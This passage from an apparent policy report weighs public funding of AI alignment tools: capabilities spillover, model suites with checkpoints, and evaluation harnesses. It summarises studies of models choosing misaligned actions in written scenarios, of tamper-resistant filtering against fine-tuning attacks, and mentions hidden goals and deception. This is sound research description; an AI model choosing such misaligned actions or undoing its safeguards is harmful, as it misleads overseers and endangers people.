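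Strict rules about evidence could push money towards properties that are easy to measure. A test for rude language is much easier to validate than one for hidden goals, partly because researchers have few natural examples of hidden goals to check a test against. A funder can accept weaker evidence for a tool that measures the harder property if the tool would be correspondingly more valuable, and treat its results as provisional. Researchers can learn a lot from such a tool while they are still looking for its faults, but it would be too early for a regulator to use it to decide whether a company may release a model.

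## Estimating how far a tool would speed up AI capabilities

An accurate measurement tool is useful to anyone who wants the measurement, including companies trying to build more capable AI. Capabilities spillover is the degree to which a tool made for alignment also speeds up that work. It can be expressed in units of time. A tool has a spillover of one month if AI systems reach a given level of ability a month earlier than they would have without it.

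Spillover is different from misuse of a released model. A criminal who writes scam emails with a model from a publicly funded suite is misusing an ability the model already has. Spillover happens when, for example, a company studies the suite's checkpoints and learns how to train its next model more cheaply. Training the released model to refuse harmful requests may reduce misuse but does not reduce spillover. A tool that contains no model can still have a large spillover.

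### How a tool speeds up capabilities

An alignment research tool can speed up AI capabilities in four ways. In the first, researchers use the tool to find out why models fail at something, and a developer uses the finding to train a better model. In the second, a developer uses the tool directly. For example, a company can run an evaluation harness on its checkpoints to decide which training run to continue, or use training-data attribution to select better data.

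Trained staff are a third route to faster capabilities, since engineers who learn to run large models on a public grant may later join a company that builds them. People also move the other way, and one interpretability researcher, commenting on the online post *Interpretability externalities case study*, argues that drawing capabilities researchers into interpretability helps alignment.

The last way a tool can speed up capabilities is by raising a company's revenue. A company may hold back a product that insults customers or ignores instructions. If a tool helps fix these problems, the company can sell the product and spend the revenue on larger models, even if the tool made no model more capable. This effect is hard to prevent because making AI do what its users want is a large part of the purpose of alignment research.

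A funder can roughly estimate the speedup from direct use by multiplying four numbers. Suppose a tool makes 5% of capabilities work 10% faster for 24 months, and there is a 50% chance that developers would otherwise have had nothing equivalent. The spillover is 0.05 × 0.1 × 24 × 0.5 = 0.06 months, or about two days. If the same tool makes 30% of alignment research 20% faster, the gain is about 0.7 months. Insight and commercial effects are much harder to estimate, as two disputed cases show.

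### Differential technology development

This test is based on differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to public policy, including government research funding, and compare it with how governments have promoted low-emission technologies to limit climate change. The approach requires a funder to foresee a technology's effects and to influence when it arrives. They find both "sometimes viable".

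*Differential technology development* made more modest claims as it was revised. Its October 2022 abstract proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation. The revised abstract describes it as one lens for generating options that then need wider consideration, and the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), drops the original name. This supports funders weighing a tool's spillover against its benefits instead of rejecting every tool that has any spillover.

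Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offer a more specific criterion. A researcher can raise a model's score on a safety measure alone, or raise it by making the model more capable in general. They regard the effect of the latter on overall safety as unclear, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. They therefore ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and to show it in two steps:

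1. Measure how much a method improves its safety goal.
2. Measure its effect on correlates of general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images.

In anomaly detection, a model flags inputs unlike those it was trained on. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, but some methods improve detection without much change in accuracy.

These two steps work for a training method, which changes a model directly. An evaluation harness changes nothing until someone acts on its results, so there is no before and after to compare. The correlations in *Safetywashing* show whether a score correlates with capability, but not whether having the score helps anyone increase capability. A funder can apply the two steps to methods that researchers have already developed with a tool, but has to estimate the rest of the tool's effect.

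### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model learns to give answers that the second rates highly. In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika used this kind of training as an example of spillover. They reasoned that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on their preferences makes it smarter.

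Five months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with RLHF. Paul Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards harder alignment problems. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argued that researchers can't study those problems productively until someone has put the basic solutions into practice, and that more ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, build directly on RLHF. He thought RLHF had added little to companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also expected others would have developed it once it mattered commercially.

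One commenter replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success more to its training as a conversational assistant for ordinary users, how easily people could access it, and the public not having noticed how good language models already were.

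The two nearly agreed on the money but not on how far releasing ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Christiano was willing to accept $10 billion once it was clear that the commenter was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year. He estimated that the release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because of a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition much fiercer, and credited RLHF with at least half of that impact, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, which comes to a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days).

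Neither side had a comparison that isolated the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate highly rated answers and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano considered the difference between them modest, but other commenters pointed out that the newer model might also have had different data or other improvements. The critic later cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as a sign of what happens without RLHF. That claim relied on another person's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and one reply argued that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

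The case shows that an alignment technique can become part of a very successful product. Measuring how much RLHF contributed would have required releasing the same underlying model, with the same interface, both with and without RLHF. Even that comparison would not show how much sooner RLHF arrived because alignment researchers worked on it, which is what a funder needs to know.

### Hungry Hungry Hippos

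The other case concerns insight. Most language models rely on attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the compute needed to process a text grows with the square of its length. State space models instead carry a running summary from token to token, which takes less compute for long texts, but they had been worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) and designed a new state space layer called H3.

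Fu and colleagues drew on interpretability research at Anthropic into induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The Anthropic researchers had argued that such copying accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Fu and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks that require similar copying. In one, the model had to recall the token that followed a special marker. In the other, associative recall, it saw pairs of symbols and had to complete one of them. The older state space layers, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did poorly, so Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to remember earlier tokens and compare them. They then trained larger models on web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

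| Layer | Marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | | |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | |

This is better evidence of spillover than a citation, because Fu and colleagues explain how the tasks shaped their design, and H3 on its own did much better than the older layers. But they had other sources too. They cite a 2016 paper for associative recall, and linear attention, an existing method, supplied the multiplication that H3 uses to compare tokens. Much of their gain in speed came from a separate algorithm that uses graphics processors more efficiently.

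The last column of the table also weakens the claim. With two attention layers added, H3 beat a standard transformer by 1.0 point, but Gated State Spaces, which had failed the marker task, beat the transformer by 0.8. So most of the improvement in the hybrid models didn't depend on the layer that interpretability had helped inspire.

H3's later influence is uncertain. According to *Interpretability externalities case study*, interpretability also inspired a successor called Hyena, but a commenter on the post said in 2023 that they knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had contributed to state-of-the-art models. *Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in efficient language models, cites H3, Hyena and the induction-heads research. Developers have kept building hybrids, such as the open model Olmo Hybrid, but they might have done so without H3, and H3's designers might have succeeded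 without the research on induction heads. The case shows that spillover through insight can happen, but not how much time it saved.

### A break-even for spillover

When a reader claimed that RLHF must be harmful if it had any effect on capabilities, Christiano answered that the harm "must be quantitatively compared against positive effects". A simple way to do this is to estimate how many months a tool brings forward progress on safety (*s*) and on capabilities (*c*). The tool passes if

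*s* > *w* × *c*

where *w* is the number of months of safety progress needed to make up for one month of faster capabilities. If *s* is 6 and *c* is 1, the tool passes as long as *w* is below 6. With *w* at 3 the net benefit is worth three months of safety progress, and with *w* at 10 the net harm is worth four. The numbers are large for a single tool, but the result depends only on the ratio of *s* to *c*. The funder still has to compare the net benefit with the tool's cost.

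People who agree on *s* and *c* can disagree about *w*. If the goal is to have alignment methods ready before dangerous AI systems are, a month of faster capabilities cancels a month of safety progress, and *w* is 1. But some alignment research can't start until more advanced systems exist. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, and thinks slowing progress now would lead to faster progress later. If getting those systems a month earlier also brings safety forward by 0.6 months, *w* falls to 0.4.

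Others think *w* is well above 1. Legislators and regulators also need time, and a product that draws more companies into a race may make them all less careful. Someone who thinks these effects do as much harm as losing two months of safety research would add 2 to *w*. People who expect great benefits from AI, such as new medicines, would lower *w*, some of them below zero. A government should therefore choose a range for *w* before it sees the applications, and apply the same range to all of them.

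The average value of *c* can also obscure a small chance of disaster. If there is a 95% chance that *c* is 0.2 months and a 5% chance that it is 16 months, the average is about 1 month, and four-fifths of that comes from the unlikely case. The commenter who doubted the importance of H3 similarly argued that few such advances last, but a single one could have a very large effect. So one published case with little effect is weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

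### Would companies find the results anyway?

Large AI companies have many more people working on capabilities than there are in the whole alignment field, and they may soon discover on their own whatever they would learn from a public tool. If there is an 80% chance that they would find a result at about the same time without the tool, the expected spillover from that result falls by 80%.

Applicants have to apply this argument consistently, though. If a company would have built the whole tool and shared it, public money adds little to *s* as well as to *c*. The critic of RLHF complained that people had defended their research as work that wouldn't otherwise happen, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its commercial effects were inevitable. A funder can ask for evidence that companies already have a private equivalent that outsiders can't use. If they do, a public tool adds a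 lot to alignment research outside the companies and little to capabilities.

The timing of a capability can matter even if its arrival is inevitable. *Differential technological development*, an online post, quotes Bostrom's conjecture that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible. The post argues that this conjecture is compatible with trying to influence which technologies come first.

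### Secrecy and the zero-spillover rule

Some researchers would rather keep risky results private. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, an online discussion, one participant prefers invitation-only workshops to open publication, because improving capabilities is easier than understanding them and more people are trying to do it. But outsiders can't check private results, so errors in a shared tool last longer. Others in these discussions think barriers to publishing would seriously damage interpretability as an academic field. Another participant in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* would withhold a result only if they had a specific reason to suspect that it advances capabilities. Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, describes a similar policy there. The company treats no research area as automatically safe to publish, weighs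 each release individually, and has a formal review for difficult cases.

A rule that allowed no spillover would exclude nearly every useful tool, though it would be simpler to apply. Software that reads a model's activations can be used for any purpose, and a reliable test helps anyone trying to improve a model's score on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise the most cautious researchers to aim for almost no effect on capabilities, and argue that this is possible on plenty of neglected problems. This advice is more realistic for someone choosing a research project than for a funder whose tools have to serve many agendas.

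If an applicant argues that *c* is tiny because findings seldom affect real models, the funder should also check whether *s* is tiny for the same reason. One critic of interpretability noted that it has led to few lasting improvements in capabilities, but to just as few in alignment.

### When AI systems do the research

The 2023 debates were mostly about people who read a paper and acted on it. By 2026 models were carrying out research projects themselves, as Pachocki describes. Such a model can read a tool's code and try the tool on a company's models soon after release, so less time may pass between publication and spillover.

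Faster AI research can also multiply the effect. Suppose each month gained brings later progress forward by a further *r* months, because better AI systems help to build their successors. The total spillover is then

*c* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *c* / (1 − *r*)

for *r* below 1. If *r* is 0.5, a spillover of one month becomes two. A tool with *s* of 6 would then pass only if *w* were below 3. If AI speeds up alignment research by the same factor, *s* doubles too and the original threshold of 6 returns.

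Whether automation speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally probably depends on how easily AI systems can check the results of each. A capabilities experiment often produces a score that a program can calculate, while many alignment results still need human judgement. If so, automation speeds up capabilities research more. This strengthens the case for tools that let AI systems check alignment results reliably, although a company could use the same checks to train more marketable models.

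Publishing a program adds little to *c* if a company's AI can write an equivalent one in a few days. A large set of human judgements or a carefully validated test is harder to copy, so publishing one may add more to both *s* and *c*. A funder should look most closely at the parts of a tool that are hardest to reproduce.

### Delay, restricted access and narrower scope

A funder can often reduce spillover without rejecting the tool, but each way of doing so also reduces reuse. In the hypothetical example below, the values for open release are the ones used above.

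| Release | *s* | *c* | Net, *w* = 1 | Net, *w* = 3 | Net, *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 6 | 1 | +5.0 | +3.0 | −4.0 |
| Public release after a year | 5 | 0.7 | +4.3 | +2.9 | −2.0 |
| Tiered access | 4 | 0.3 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +1.0 |
| Narrower scope | 3 | 0.1 | +2.9 | +2.7 | +2.0 |

A restriction is worth having if *w* times the reduction in *c* is greater than the reduction in *s*. Tiered access here reduces safety progress by two months and spillover by 0.7 months, so it beats open release only if *w* is above about 2.9.

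Under delayed release, a small group of alignment researchers uses the tool before it becomes public. This works well for a tool that companies would soon build for themselves, because the delay may cover most of the period in which releasing it would speed up capabilities. Delay is a poor choice for a tool that will soon be obsolete. In the earlier example of a tool with a 40% chance each year of becoming useless, everyone outside the group loses nearly half of the expected 2.3 useful years if release is delayed by a year.

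Under tiered access, anyone can use some functions but must apply to use others. A hosted service can enforce this by checking users and logging their experiments, but nobody can recall software that people have already downloaded. Someone also has to be paid to judge the applications, and small groups and researchers with unfashionable agendas may give up on applying. Excluding AI companies would also shut out their alignment researchers, who may be among the tool's main users. Companies could be given access on the condition that they use the tool only for safety, but compliance is hard to check.

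Narrowing the scope means funding only the functions that help alignment most, such as detecting hidden goals, and leaving out general diagnostics for training. One participant in the H3 discussion recommended studying how models represent values, because broad exploration mostly produces findings that help capabilities. Another replied that broad work is more likely to reveal problems nobody had thought to look for. A narrow tool also tends to serve fewer agendas and to be more vulnerable to a change of paradigm, so *s* may fall more than the funder expects.

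If the estimates are close, as they are in the table when *w* is 3, the funder can start with restricted access and open the tool later. It can't effectively restrict a tool after releasing it openly, so an applicant who wants immediate open release of a tool that is expensive to reproduce should have to explain what would be lost by restricting it for a few months.

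## Judging open model suites with training checkpoints

An open model suite usually costs more than the other two kinds of tool, and NSF has already committed $75 million to a project that builds such models. NSF is paying mainly for strong models that scientists in other fields can use. The alignment experiments described below needed smaller, cheaper models, so a funder should judge the two kinds of suite separately.

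### What checkpoints make possible

The non-profit research group EleutherAI led the work on Pythia, a suite built for experiments. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a version of it without near-duplicates. They saved 154 checkpoints of every model: one before training, ten during the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. No comparable suite at the time offered more than 30 checkpoints for all its models.

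All the models in each set received the same text in the same order, and a published tool reconstructs every batch. Biderman and colleagues used the checkpoints to study whether models do better on questions whose terms are common in the training data. This correlation appeared after about 65,000 training steps in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, but was largely absent from smaller models.

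Biderman and colleagues also repeated the last 7% of training, and separately the last 21%, after changing most masculine pronouns in the text to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender bias on a benchmark designed to measure it. Rerunning the last 7% takes about a fourteenth of the compute of a full run.

A difference between two runs can also be due to chance, because the random seed sets a model's initial weights and the order of its data. To measure this, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, producing about 7,000 new checkpoints from the 45 runs. Accuracy was mostly stable, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers. Models that differed only in their seed also gave different answers to many questions. On two sets of science questions, their agreement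 was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study stopped at 410 million parameters because of computing costs.

### The suites in use today

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, makes the Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, released with data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of training. The stages include pretraining, in which a model learns to predict general text, and post-training, which turns it into a chat assistant or a reasoning model. Researchers can compare the same model before and after it learned to reason in writing, a comparison Pythia doesn't allow.

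In November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite meant for researchers with modest computing power, and described it in *Introducing Olmicro*. The table's checkpoint count comes from oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news report.

| Suite | Parameters | Checkpoints | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 per model | Finished set, still in use |
| PolyPythias | 14 million to 410 million | About 7,000 new ones | Finished set |
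| Olmo 3 | 7 billion and 32 billion | All stages of training | Ai2 still develops the training software |
| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 1,707 in total | New |

Ai2 is the more clearly active of the two developers. In October 2026 it released Olmo-core 3, a redesigned version of its training software. Pythia's files don't change, so it needs little upkeep but doesn't reflect newer designs.

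Recent papers are better evidence of use than download counts. Ai2's former chief executive cited more than 33 million downloads, GeekWire reported, but that figure covers over 300 models and other releases. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (October 2026) uses 27 steps of Pythia's training and 42 checkpoints of Olmo 3. *Answering in the User's Variety* (October 2026) uses Olmo models saved after successive stages of post-training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses OLMo 2 because the researchers knew of no better model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints, which suggests there are few substitutes.

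None of these three papers is about alignment. They help the case for a general science budget, but a funder of alignment research should count them separately.

### Two experiments that needed control of pretraining

Developers often train a finished model not to reveal dangerous knowledge, but anyone who has the weights can usually undo this with a little more training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues asked whether a model would be harder to tamper with if it had never been trained on the dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using Pythia's architecture.

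One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a final stage of higher-quality text. A milder filter used a second program to restore harmless documents in the final stage.

The filtered models did about as well as chance on one test of hazardous knowledge, and no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. But that attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could train the models for much longer. Filtering failed when the question came with a passage containing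 the answer, as it might if the model had a search tool.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied what the training text said about AI. Novels and safety papers often describe AI systems that misbehave, and a model trained on such text might learn to behave similarly. The team compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained one on ordinary data and one on data with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the data, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose harmful actions in one model's documents and good actions in the other's.

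Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 written scenarios. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of them. Tice and colleagues wrote no such documents for the other 1,503, to test whether the effect would generalise. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
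|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

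Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. The fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be due to the random seed, especially as there was a similar fall in the other scenarios. The rise from 45% to 51% could be chance, and there was no similar rise in the other scenarios. Picking one of two written options is much simpler than acting in the world, so the experiment shows that training text affects these choices but not that it makes an AI agent safe.

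Both teams had to train new models for their experiments, which they could not have done with finished checkpoints alone. They mostly reused designs, data and software. Tice and colleagues started their ordinary model from a *Deep Ignorance* checkpoint, which saved them most of one run, and took their post-training data from Olmo 3. They write that their paper "would not have materialised" without open work by EleutherAI, Ai2 and others. A funder that counted only model downloads would miss much of this reuse.

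Each full training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 graphics processor, or $40,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use for Olmo 3. Changing only the last tenth of training would cost roughly $4,000 if a suitable checkpoint already exists. Tice and colleagues found that such late changes gave most of the benefit, so a suite that makes them easy could support about ten experiments for the price of one full run.

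### Do the findings carry over to frontier systems?

These models are far weaker than the systems that worry governments most. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released flagship models in November 2026, none of which can be downloaded, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Outside researchers therefore can't repeat pretraining experiments on them.

Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said in January 2026 that the agency would be priced out of the very highest end of AI computing, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. But she said researchers "have to be in shooting distance", or they have no path from testing an idea to using it on a large scale. She was talking about access to computing in general. How close a model suite must come to the largest models depends on what researchers want to find out.

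Some lessons from small models carry over to larger ones. Ettinger and colleagues developed their training recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to their 32-billion-parameter model. However, very small models did no better than chance on some tests, so the team had to use substitute measures to learn from them. Pythia shows the limits of small models more clearly. A study limited to models below 2.8 billion parameters would have largely missed the link between common terms and accuracy that was found with Pythia.

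Findings about what a model knows seem more likely to carry over to larger models than findings about strategic behaviour. A larger model, like a small one, can't memorise a document that is missing from its training data, though it may be better at working out the contents from other sources. Deception in long tasks is harder to study with small models because they can't carry out such tasks. Tice and colleagues chose simple scenarios partly for this reason. They cite evidence that the effects of pretraining grow with model size, but they didn't test whether their result holds after the extensive reinforcement learning that frontier companies use.

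A funder can ask researchers to test whether findings from a suite's smaller models hold for its largest. Suppose the suite has models with 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters. Researchers run an experiment on the three smaller ones, file a prediction for the largest, and only then train it. If the prediction fails, the finding may apply only to small models. A correct prediction gives a company more reason to repeat the experiment on a frontier system. If all four models are trained on the same amount of text, the largest run costs more than twice as much as the other three combined, so the funder should reserve this test for results that look important.

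### The OMAI award

Ai2 leads NSF's Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI) project, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from NVIDIA over five years. When NSF announced the award in 2025, it promised faster discoveries, continued American leadership in AI-powered research, and open models trained on scientific data and literature. The first applications include discovering new materials and predicting what proteins do. NSF also mentioned "core weaknesses in today's large language models", but not alignment.

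Ai2 opened OMAI's computing cluster in May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues that open development gets more value from the same computing because others can reuse the experiments. It cites internal research estimating that, in some cases, 82% of a training effort goes to exploratory work rather than the final model.

That estimate affects budgets. Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Most of that went to applying a recipe the team had already developed. If it were only 18% of the effort, the total cost would be about $15 million before salaries. A small suite that copies an established design needs much less exploration.

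Ai2 also lost many of the people who knew how to do the work. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. GeekWire reported that by May at least ten former staff, including the core of the Olmo group, had joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team. Six of them are among Olmo 3's 30 listed core contributors. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo and is one of OMAI's co-principal investigators, also went to Microsoft but kept her university post. Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, stayed at Ai2.

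At about the same time, Ai2's main private funder, the $3.1 billion Fund for Science and Technology, was moving from an overall annual budget for Ai2 to funding individual proposals. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the fund was likely to favour practical applications over open foundation models. The fund said its strategies were still under development, and Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded.

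Olmicro and Olmo-core 3 appeared after the departures, so Ai2 can still train models and maintain its software. Still, funding a suite is risky when it depends on a few people whom a large company can hire. A funder probably can't match Microsoft's pay, but it can make the grant conditional on a second institution being able to run the training software.

### Additionality and reuse

Companies increasingly supply strong open models. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports new releases from both companies in October 2026, and UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026) reports Amazon's first open model in December. Such models can bring customers to a company's cloud services or chips. Public money may still be useful for supplying the training data and checkpoints that many open models lack.

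Even with those included, Olmo isn't the only choice. Ettinger and colleagues compare it with other fully open models, including Marin, Apertus and K2-V2. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scored higher on average than Marin and Apertus in mathematics and programming, but an updated 70-billion-parameter version of K2-V2 scored higher than Olmo 3 in mathematics.

A company has much less reason to train a set of small models that differ only in whether their training data included hazardous biology. The change at Ai2's private funder also makes public money more likely to support work that would not otherwise happen. In the earlier example of a tool with a six-year life, if the chance that someone else would provide the tool falls from 70% to 40%, the additional years of use rise from 2.5 to 4. But a funder should first find out whether Olmicro already meets researchers' needs, and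 pay only for what it lacks.

Reuse within alignment covers at least three of Open Philanthropy's five clusters. *Deep Ignorance* concerns resistance to attack, and *Alignment Pretraining* concerns misbehaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues also cite model transparency studies of how internal circuits develop in Pythia. These examples don't replace a full count of users, which should include groups that reuse a suite's code or data.

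### Spillover from Olmo Hybrid

Ai2's *NSF OMAI* lists eight releases, all models or methods for building models. One is Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that Ai2 released in March 2026. It combines attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text. Ai2 reports that it matches earlier models with much less training data and is about twice as efficient in some cases.

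That figure makes the spillover easier to estimate than in most cases. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so halving the data halves the compute. Suppose companies' own research doubles their training efficiency every year. The finding would then give a company with nothing similar up to 12 months of such progress. If there is a 5% chance that the leading companies lacked an equivalent, and training efficiency accounts for half of their overall progress, the expected spillover is 12 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.3 months. With a 50% chance, it would be 3 months.

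All these numbers except the doubling in efficiency are hypothetical, and Ai2's result may not hold for much larger models. A low chance seems reasonable because companies already build hybrids. According to oaoage, newer hybrids such as Qwen3.5 do better than Olmicro on long texts. But Ai2's argument for sharing exploratory work also applies to companies, which can use the same experiments to avoid expensive mistakes.

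The two alignment experiments probably had much less spillover. Adding good examples to the training text lowered average scores on capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, and filtering out hazardous biology gave no general improvement. Companies can learn little about building better models from a suite that copies published designs. Such a suite can still stay current by copying new designs once they are public. Olmicro, for example, has one attention layer for every four recurrent ones, so researchers can use it to check whether findings about ordinary transformers also hold for hybrids.

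### Verdict

| Test | Small suite for experiments | Competitive open model |
|---|---|---|
| Public need | Strong, unless an existing suite will do | Weak for the weights, stronger for data and checkpoints |
| Reuse across agendas | Promising, but needs a proper count | Broad, but much of it outside alignment |
| Robustness to paradigm change | Ages quickly, but is cheap to replace | Closer to current systems, but expensive to replace |
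| Measurement validity | Good for controlled comparisons, with uncertain transfer | Better for complex behaviour, but repeated runs cost too much |
| Capabilities spillover | Very low with published designs | Higher if the team looks for better designs |

A small suite deserves public funding if it meets five conditions:

1. The developers train at least three models with different seeds at each size.
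2. The suite covers several sizes, and researchers predict important results for the largest before they train it.
3. Outside groups can restart training from a checkpoint with different data, and the grant includes computing time for them.
4. The developers use published designs and replace the suite when it no longer resembles current systems.
5. A second institution can run the training software.

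A suite of models with 0.4, 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, with three seeds per size and 550 billion tokens per run, would need about 100,000 H100 hours, which would cost $200,000. Four engineers for three years would cost $3 million at the salaries used earlier, and 50 full runs for outside groups would cost another $2 million. The total of $5.2 million is about 3% of OMAI's budget.

An alignment budget shouldn't pay for a competitive open model. A science agency may have good reasons to fund one, and an alignment funder can then pay for additions such as extra checkpoints or a version trained without certain data. Adding to a large model is also a better way to study long tasks and written reasoning than using small models, which handle both badly. The funder should agree on these additions with the developers before training starts, because nobody can recover a checkpoint that wasn't saved.

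## Judging evaluation harnesses

Researchers use an evaluation harness to compare models or checkpoints by running the same benchmark on each under the same conditions. Tests of AI agents also need secure hosting, meaning machines where an agent can run code without reaching anything outside the test. One grant proposal may cover the harness software, the benchmarks and the hosting, but the case for public money is different for each.

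### How a harness runs a test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, the documentation for the Institute's harness, includes a small test of whether a model can keep track of what people believe. In one item, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The harness handles the item in five steps:

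1. Prompt: it takes the question from a dataset, which also holds the correct answer ("pantry"), and adds an instruction to reason step by step.
2. Model call: it sends the prompt to the model and collects the answer. In this test it also has the model critique that answer.
3. Tools: this item needs none. In a test of an agent, the model can ask to run code or search the web, and the harness carries out the request and returns the result.
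4. Scoring: a language model compares the final answer with the correct one.
5. Log: the harness saves a record of the run, so that researchers can read individual answers as well as the total score.

Scoring a model's answers is hard. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that the best automatic way to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing is to use a language model, which is the kind of system being tested. Developers can avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions, but people seldom use AI systems that way. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes too.

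### Who maintains the two main harnesses

EleutherAI maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, which is meant to run any benchmark on any model without prescribing which benchmarks matter. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) lists more than 60 academic benchmarks and reports use in hundreds of papers and inside dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere. These are the developers' own figures, and they don't show how much of the use is for alignment research.

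Inspect is more closely tied to safety work. JJ Allaire, founder of the software company RStudio, developed it during a sabbatical at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Husain's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (2025). The Institute released it in May 2024. The Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect and that its companion collection, Inspect Evals, has over 200 ready-made tests. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection.

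The collection's costs give an idea of what upkeep requires. Arcadia Impact managed it in 2025 and had delivered about £110,000 of work by that September, according to its funding proposal, *Inspect Evals*. It had asked the Institute to pay for the equivalent of 3.0 full-time staff, but the Institute's £53,000 contract for the next three months covered 1.2. Arcadia therefore asked donors for $50,000 and got it, partly from two AI safety researchers with money to give away, who both thought a larger funder should take over. The donations brought the three-month budget to £90,000, equivalent to £360,000 a year for about three staff.

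Volunteers and small grants also keep these projects going. Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect* describes a contributor who planned two months of work, stayed for seven, and got 56 changes accepted across the Inspect projects. A funder can't count on such generosity every year. The collection has since stopped accepting code from people who haven't been approved in advance, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), so its paid staff now matter more.

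### The harness is part of the measurement

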